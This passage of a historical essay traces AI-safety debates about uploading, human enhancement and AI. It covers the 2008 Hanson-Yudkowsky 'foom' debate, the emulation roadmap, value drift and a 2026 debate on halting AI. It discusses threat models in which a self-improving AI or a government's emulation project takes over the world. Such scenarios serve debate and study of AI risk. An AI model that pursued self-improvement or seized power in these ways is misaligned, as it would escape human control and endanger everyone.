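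The philosopher Nick Beckstead defended long shots by comparing them with voting. A voter in some American states has about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, but voting can still be reasonable. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 70 million living people on average, so even a 1 in 10 million chance of doing that would be worth about seven lives. Karnofsky did not object to small probabilities that he could estimate with confidence, but he could not estimate the institute's chance of success at all. His complaint also applies to the choice of priorities. The importance of avoiding extinction is an equally good reason to fund goal theory, policy or brain research, so it cannot explain or justify choosing one over the others.

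### One institute and today's field

The institute later concentrated on technical work for other reasons as well. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), one participant explained the move from strategy to technical research at the beginning of that year. The participant's reasons, which did not involve uploading, were that nobody else would do the technical work and that some strategic insights would come only from doing it.

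The old debate explains much less about priorities outside the institute. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* questions how far people should trust Yudkowsky's forecasts, but acknowledges that he developed many of the first arguments about AI risk. Readers met those arguments on Less Wrong and later in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues emphasised how web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions sustain the present community. Most people who joined through these channels never had to choose between den Otter's plan and Yudkowsky's.

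The problem of giving machines the right goals was also older than the mailing lists. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who use a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. Good's hope for a docile machine raised the same problem five years later. Even without the Extropians, somebody would probably have returned to the problem once machines became capable enough.

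Machine-learning researchers also ran into the problem in their own experiments. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues wanted a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in a formula. They showed a person pairs of short video clips and asked which looked more like a backflip. A neural network learned to predict the answers and used them to score the robot's movements, and the robot trained to maximise that score. The training took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of the person's time. Companies later used versions of this method to train chatbots.

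This work addressed goal specification, but it used the trained networks and reinforcement learning that the institute had not pursued. The two histories still overlap. Shane Legg, who co-wrote the paper, had co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years after his exchange with Yudkowsky. Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis had met Thiel, an early investor in DeepMind, through the institute's Singularity Summit.

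## The return of the human-first argument

By the end of 2002 Yudkowsky had accepted that he did not know how to build a safe AI, which weakened his case against uploading. He had rejected uploading in 1999 because it would come too late. It was still a long way off, but the AI he had preferred now looked far more dangerous. Over the next several years he and most of his colleagues came to hope that uploads would arrive first, though they did not become confident that they would.

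### Emulations in the 2008 debate

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson argued for several weeks on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether a single AI could improve itself quickly enough to take over the world. They called this going "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts, along with contributions from the economist James Miller and from Carl Shulman, a co-author of the Singularity Institute's 2010 overview.

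Hanson expected emulations to come before other kinds of human-level AI, and on 22 November he described how they might arrive. Investors would not fund a trillion-dollar project with a 1 per cent chance of success, even though it might be worth its cost to society. Once the price fell below a billion dollars, dozens of groups would try, and most would fail within a decade. Eventually one would produce an emulation that was "clearly sane and cooperative" but too expensive to sell. While that group cut costs, rivals would copy its methods, and Hanson doubted that it could stay much more than a year ahead. Sales would begin when an emulation cost less than a human worker's wages. The winners might make trillions of dollars, and one nation might become as dominant as Britain was after the Industrial Revolution, but nobody would take over the world.

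Shulman thought somebody might. A government could scan a few loyal experts, test copies of them for loyalty, and then run millions of copies that all started with the same aims. It could regularly reset them to saved versions, and have the earlier versions check whether any change had altered the later ones' values. The copies would then work on making emulations cheaper. Shulman described their progress with a simple equation:

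rate of growth of *s* = *h* × *e*(*s*)

Here *s* is the number of researcher-years already spent on improving emulations, *h* is the amount of hardware, and *e* is the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Each improvement increases *e*, which puts more researchers to work on the next one. If *e* rises in proportion to *s*, knowledge grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to *h*. A project that doubled its knowledge in a year would take about five weeks to do so with ten times the hardware. If *e* rises more slowly than *s*, growth is slower than exponential, and if *e* rises faster than *s*, the growth rate keeps increasing until something else limits it. Shulman pointed out that steady doubling requires *e* to rise exactly in proportion to *s*, and that a government could suddenly give the project much of a nation's computing power.

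Hanson called this "a basic economic confusion", because a firm that uses its own emulations as researchers gives up the money it could have earned by renting them out, so their labour is not cheap. Miller added that a rival with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed to catch up. Shulman replied that the leader would still get far more research for each dollar as long as nobody else had the design, and that lenders could not count on courts to enforce their contracts afterwards. Hanson's argument works well if the leader rents its emulations to everyone, because its rivals can then hire the same researchers, but badly if a government keeps them to itself.

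They also disagreed about what would happen to everybody else. Shulman argued that powerful people have a selfish reason not to abuse those they can trade with or tax, and that this reason would disappear once human labour was worth less than the cost of keeping a person alive. Hanson compared Shulman's comments to "crazy paranoid rants" and said that war was rare and getting rarer. Den Otter and More had disagreed in much the same way in 1999, but Shulman, unlike den Otter, concluded that treaties backed by inspection were needed, so that nobody would have to trust the leading developer.

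Yudkowsky put emulations in the "modified-human family" and expected its usual problems, including nice people "all slowly going insane in the same way". He didn't believe emulations who were faster, smarter and more numerous than their owners would put up with being owned for more than a week. He also objected to Hanson's cost-cutting, because he thought anyone who could make an emulation a thousand times more efficient without driving it mad would understand it well enough to upgrade it, and perhaps to write an AI. Hanson answered that the first emulations would probably include far more detail than they needed, and that engineers could look for shortcuts with a willing volunteer.

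Shulman asked when AI written from scratch would arrive. He thought a million copies of John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, each running a thousand times faster than a person, could probably build a superhuman AI within a month. If so, putting uploads first would still leave the problem of machine goals for the uploads to solve. They might be better at solving it, and they would certainly face it sooner.

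### The emulation roadmap

Hanson assumed in his story that somebody could emulate a brain. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) tried to work out what that would require. Anders Sandberg had been another prominent member of Extropians, and the report grew out of a May 2007 workshop in Oxford. Hanson, Leitl and Merkle all took part, so several people from the old argument helped turn it into a research plan.

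The plan follows the usual outline of uploading (scan a brain, interpret the images and run the resulting model) but adds a simulated body and surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation had a clear goal, unlike AI, where nobody could measure how far away success was.

The main uncertainty was how much detail a copy needs. Most workshop participants guessed that it would have to include at least individual neurons and their connections, and perhaps the electrical behaviour of each part of a neuron or its chemistry. They thought this would require images with a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when a million dollars would buy enough computing power to run a copy of a human brain at normal speed. They extrapolated the optimistic dates from the recent fall in the cost of supercomputing, and the cautious dates from the slower fall for ordinary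 machines.

| What the model includes | Operations per second | Optimistic date | Cautious date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing neurons and their connections | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrical behaviour of each part of a neuron | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| Neurons' chemistry as well | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* concluded that human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if modelling the brain's electrical activity was enough. The first supercomputer to reach 10^18 operations per second on the standard test did so in 2022 and cost about $600 million, so the paper's optimistic trend for computing costs was much too optimistic.

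Sandberg and Bostrom proposed emulating worms and insects first, then mice, larger mammals and finally people. The experiments on larger mammals would show how well memory and individuality survived and would reveal safety problems. Den Otter had wanted to learn roughly the same things from his apes. For insects and snails, they suggested training the animal before scanning it, then checking whether the emulation remembered the training.

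How much warning people would get depended on which part of the plan took longest. If computing power was the last obstacle, emulations of larger and larger animals would appear over many years, and society could prepare. If the last obstacle was scanning resolution or knowledge of neurons, powerful enough computers would already exist, and researchers might go from simple animals to humans very quickly. Uploading would therefore be gradual only if the hardware came last, though human-first supporters had usually thought of it as the gradual route.

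### Hoping for uploads

After one of the institute's annual Singularity Summits, probably the one in 2009, a smaller group met for workshops. One participant later wrote that almost everyone there, including Yudkowsky, Hanson and all the institute's people, hoped uploads would come before AI, and that the only exceptions were people who were building AI and not working on making it friendly. Yudkowsky remembered the wish as unanimous and called it the main surprise of the workshops. Both accounts include him among those who hoped for uploads first, although ten years earlier he had told den Otter that he would sooner trust an AI than an upgraded version of himself.

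One person who had talked to several of those present thought the wish came mostly from fear of a hard takeoff rather than enthusiasm for emulation. That fits the arguments people were making. Supporters of uploads now counted the brain's messiness as a safety feature, because a mind that nobody could easily rewrite would not improve itself overnight. They also pointed out that people know far more about how humans behave than about how an unspecified AI would. Their final argument was that an emulation tends to work properly or not at all. The builders of an AI might get a powerful machine sooner by neglecting its goals, but an emulation accurate enough to think would probably also have motives close to the original person's.

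People could hope that emulations would come first without working to develop them. The participant who described the workshop thought it was hard to change how fast a whole field advances, and easier to publish good analyses of both routes. If AI came first, people would have little time to prepare, so research on its risks was especially valuable. If emulations came first, preparation could help them agree on rules for AI before anybody built it. Early in 2010, another contributor to the discussion reported that researchers at the institute and at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute thought emulations first would "probably" be better, but that further analysis might easily change their minds.

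### Brain-inspired AI

Yudkowsky did not act on his wish because he thought the research needed to produce accurate uploads would produce a dangerous AI first. He had no objection to the uploads themselves, and said the institute would take them if it could get them.

Researchers might need only a few general principles, such as how the cortex learns, to build a powerful AI, whereas copying a particular person requires getting nearly everything right, including the details that make that person distinct. They would probably discover those principles long before they could copy a whole brain, and somebody would put them into a machine. The machine would have some of the brain's abilities without a human upbringing or a faithful copy of human emotions. Sandberg and Bostrom had mentioned the same possibility as a benefit, since success with the brain's circuits and learning rules could help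 AI.

A reader told Yudkowsky that this was not enough to settle the question. By Yudkowsky's own account, making an AI friendly was extremely difficult, so the risk from brain research had to be compared with the small chance that anybody would solve that problem in time. The reader had never seen such a comparison. The following one uses invented numbers. Suppose that without extra brain research, people have a 15 per cent chance of a good outcome. With it, a good outcome has a 70 per cent chance if accurate uploads come first and a 5 per cent chance if brain-inspired AI does. If uploads have a 30 per cent chance of winning that race, the overall chance of a good outcome is:

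0.30 × 0.70 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 24.5%

In that case, the research is worth doing. If uploads have only a 10 per cent chance of winning, the total falls to 11.5 per cent and the research makes things worse. The two options are equal when uploads have about a 15 per cent chance. A person could therefore agree with Yudkowsky that brain-inspired AI would probably come first and still want to fund brain research.

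Another reader described how uploads might arrive before AI. Somebody emulates the brain of a small mammal at a thousandth of normal speed. Emulating a human brain at full speed would take about a million times as much computing power, but the demonstration persuades the armed forces to spend billions. If programmers can make the software much more efficient, human uploads follow within a few years, and AI researchers have little time to use what the neuroscientists have learned. If programmers can't, uploads have to wait about twenty years for better computers, which leaves plenty of time for AI to be built first.

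AI did overtake human enhancement, but not in the way Yudkowsky feared. Today's neural networks borrow only loosely from the brain, and their builders did not need a detailed map of one. His objection matters less than it seemed to in 2010, because holding back brain research now would do little to slow AI.

### Values that drift

The other main objection applied even if accurate uploads did come first. Critics on LessWrong argued that unmodified uploads would think faster but no more wisely, and might simply build a dangerous AI sooner. To do better, they would have to become more intelligent, and nobody knew how to make a person much more intelligent without changing what they wanted.

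Nothing would pull an enhanced person's values back after a change. If an upgrade makes someone care slightly less about honesty, they will have no wish to return to their old view and will choose the next upgrade by their new standards. If the changes are random and equally large, they partly cancel out, but the typical distance from the person's original values still grows with the square root of the number of upgrades. That distance is ten times as large after 100 upgrades as after one, and a hundred times as large after 10,000, even if no single change looks alarming.

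A defender of uploading replied that people's values have always changed and that few of us regret all of those changes. Yudkowsky's own 2004 proposal would have an AI predict what people would want if they were more intelligent. The defender said uploading would make this prediction unnecessary, because people would become more intelligent and find out what they wanted. The defender added that a large and varied population could correct individuals who went wrong. The critics answered that an extrapolation is supposed to follow from what people care about now, whereas an upgrade might alter their values through an accident of brain chemistry. They also said a varied population would not help much if every upload used the same faulty procedure.

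By the end, the defender agreed that an AI with reliably human goals would be better than uploads if both were available, and the remaining disagreement was about time. Uploads might be ready sooner, and some drift in their values could be acceptable if it prevented a worse disaster. The best compromise anybody suggested resembled Shulman's government project from 2008. A closely managed group of uploads would stop other people from building AI, make no risky changes to themselves, and spend what would feel to them like a very long time working out how to build it safely. This might keep their values stable, but it would give them unchecked power over everyone else.

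### Smarter researchers

Enhancing living people avoids many of the difficulties of uploading. In 2013 a member of MIRI's staff reviewed the idea on LessWrong, using Justin Shovelain's old notes on the "IA first" case. The strongest argument for it was that Friendly AI might be too hard for existing researchers. Perhaps only a large team with IQs above 200 could solve it, while people with IQs of 130 to 170 could build an unfriendly AI with a few more decades of trial and error. In that case enhancement or uploading would have to come first.

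The reviewer doubted this. He thought people with IQs of 130 to 170 could solve the problem in 50 to 150 years if nobody was racing them. If they failed, he thought it would be for lack of rationality and philosophical skill, which might not improve much with IQ above about 140. He also thought enhancement would be hard to limit to safety researchers. It might work if the treatment carried, say, a 10 per cent risk of cancer, because only very dedicated people would accept it. Otherwise AI developers would use it too, the whole economy would speed up, and dangerous AI might arrive sooner. He leaned towards thinking that slower economic growth would improve humanity's chances.

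The reviewer had asked whether ordinary researchers could solve the problem, but one commenter thought it mattered more how often they would wrongly believe they had. If people got only one attempt, a team that was better at noticing its own mistakes would help a great deal. This argument holds even if ordinary people can build Friendly AI, and it is a better reason for enhancement than the one the reviewer rejected.

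Bostrom treated the subject more cautiously in *Superintelligence* (2014). The book covered biological enhancement as well as the two routes that *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a guide to the book, describes as writing intelligent algorithms by hand and replicating a brain in great detail. He expected little from implants, because surgery carries risks such as infection and bleeding, and a healthy person can already get most of the benefits by looking at a screen. An implant also could not simply copy knowledge from one head to another, because each brain develops its own way of representing what it knows.

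Bostrom was more hopeful about selecting embryos. He thought raising people's intelligence would probably help with controlling AI, since that depends more on foresight than on trial and error. He was unsure about promoting emulation, because it might lead to brain-inspired AI, and even if it succeeded, people would probably face a second dangerous transition later, when the emulations built an AI. He thought somebody might still reasonably favour emulation if they were very pessimistic about solving the AI control problem and not very worried about those risks.

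### Enhancement after a halt

The 2013 review had mentioned the work of David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, as a possible way to get accurate emulations before AI. Ten years later *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue on LessWrong, discussed his outline of a plan that he thought might, with unlimited funding, produce human uploads before 2040. Uploading added a third option to the usual two of slowing AI down and making safety research more productive, which was to run the safety researchers faster. By then AI was advancing so quickly that 2040 looked late to many people in the field, much as it had to Yudkowsky in 1999.

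Yudkowsky now wants to stop AI first. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. They support enhancing people, but in the book's online supplement they answer the question *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* with "No." They compare enhanced humans to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908. Such a horse might in principle outrun a car, but nobody could have made one in time to compete with the Model T, even with a twenty-year head start. Yudkowsky had given Horgan a similar comparison to explain why he worked on AI, but he and Soares now use it to argue that enhancement is "no substitute for putting a halt to AI R&D".

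They want smarter people for a different purpose, which is to find a way out of the danger while nobody is building superhuman AI. The enhanced people would only have to be clever enough to see what existing researchers have missed, including how hard the problem is, and would not have to match a superintelligence. This answers the worst part of the drift objection, because nobody would need thousands of upgrades. The plan also brings Yudkowsky close to Leitl's 2002 proposal to hold AI back until people were better able to survive it.

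In 2024 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, published a survey on LessWrong of ways to produce many people with exceptional problem-solving ability. It covered editing genes in adult brains, altering or selecting genes before birth, connecting brains to computers or to each other, transplanting neural tissue, and emulation. Benson-Tilsen summarized the options in a table and said he had made up its numbers. They are one informed person's guesses about which methods deserve attention, and are too rough to use for calculating how long a halt would have to last. He was most optimistic about genetic changes before birth.

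Those changes are slow because, as Yudkowsky noted in 1999, the children have to grow up. A child conceived at the end of 2026 will turn twenty in 2047 and then need several years to learn the subject. Companies already sell tests that rank a couple's embryos by predicted intelligence, but choosing among a handful would probably add only a few IQ points, because the tests capture only part of the inherited differences between people. Producing the people Benson-Tilsen had in mind would require methods that nobody has yet shown to be safe in humans. A halt would have to last decades to allow for this route, whereas the main pacing proposals of 2026 involved delays of months or a year or two.

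Adults could help sooner if a treatment worked on them, but nobody has shown that any gene therapy or implant makes a healthy adult much more intelligent. The remaining option, uploading, is at least as far away. Some supporters of a halt therefore think all additional effort should go into stopping AI, because the other projects will fail without a halt. They add that existing AI programs, or slightly better ones, could speed up the brain research during a halt. This seems reasonable, although governments would have to decide which programs were safe enough to keep.

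### Merging with AI

Some people hope enhancement can keep up with AI without halting AI development, because people would become part of the AI. Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, has argued that people need a fast connection to computers so they can merge with AI and not be left behind. Vinge and More expressed early versions of this hope in the 1990s.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this for much the same reasons as Bostrom. Screens already work well, and scientists do not know how the brain stores beliefs and skills. Implants that let paralysed people type and move a cursor are a real achievement, but they restore an ability most people already have. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also repeats the old worry that AI researchers might be the first to use advances in brain research.

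Even with a perfect connection to a machine, a merged person would be limited by the speed of the brain. Suppose a tenth of the work in a project has to pass through a person's neurons and the rest can run on a machine. However fast the machine becomes, the project can finish at most ten times sooner. An AI that did all the work would have no such limit. Anyone who wanted to compete would be under pressure to give the brain less and less to do, until the AI was doing nearly everything. A merged person could avoid this only if the brain's share also became faster, which would mean replacing neurons, as in den Otter's gradual uploading.

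In the 2008 debate, Hanson drew on a useful precedent. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at solving problems, including the problem of designing better computer tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson argued that if tools that improve tools could give a small group a decisive lead, Engelbart's team should have had one. Instead it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its ideas became valuable only after a large community of builders and users had added thousands of smaller ones. This suggests that the benefits of implants would spread widely and slowly, which should reassure anyone who fears that the first enhanced person will rule the world, but not anyone who needs enhancement to advance faster than AI.

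### The 2026 reunion

On 9 January 2026, More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and Natasha Vita-More met online to debate the future of AI, more than 25 years after they argued about it on Extropians. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes the discussion from the point of view of a writer in "the hardline pro-AI camp".

Yudkowsky was now the one who wanted to wait. He said that anybody who builds a superintelligence with today's methods will kill everyone, because nobody can inspect how the resulting systems work. He proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke it, and said he would consider the policy a success if humanity survived, even if it led to a conventional war. In 2002 he had complained that Leitl had no plan for holding AI back, and his own plan is now more specific and much more dangerous than any answer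 Leitl gave.

More, who in 1999 had preferred augmenting people to building independent superintelligences, stressed the danger of not using advanced AI. He said that everyone alive is dying of old age and that AI could help prevent it. According to Mindplex, which doesn't separate their views on this, Sandberg and Vita-More shared his concern. They preferred several layers of imperfect safeguards to Yudkowsky's demand for near-perfect safety, and suggested that today's programs might help build more transparent ones. Vita-More also argued against expecting perfect agreement between people and machines, because the four participants were good people who had known each other for decades and were still "not aligned".

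The old human-first proposal also returned: if nobody could align a powerful AI, perhaps people should enhance their own brains or merge with it. Yudkowsky was sceptical, as his reply to the question about keeping pace suggests. Enhancing humans without halting AI development appealed to people who thought humanity could survive AI, which he did not believe.

More's argument should be answered with numbers, because Yudkowsky himself once cited the daily death toll as a reason to hurry. About 60 million people die each year. If a safe superintelligence would prevent those deaths, a thirty-year halt would result in about 1.8 billion more, equal to a little over a fifth of the people now alive. Even if the halt made AI perfectly safe, it would save lives on balance among people now alive only if the risk of extinction without it were above roughly 22 per cent. Yudkowsky thinks the risk is close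 to 100 per cent. Someone who puts it at 5 per cent and cares only about people already living should side with More. Anyone who also counts future generations has reason to accept a long delay even if the risk is much lower than 22 per cent.
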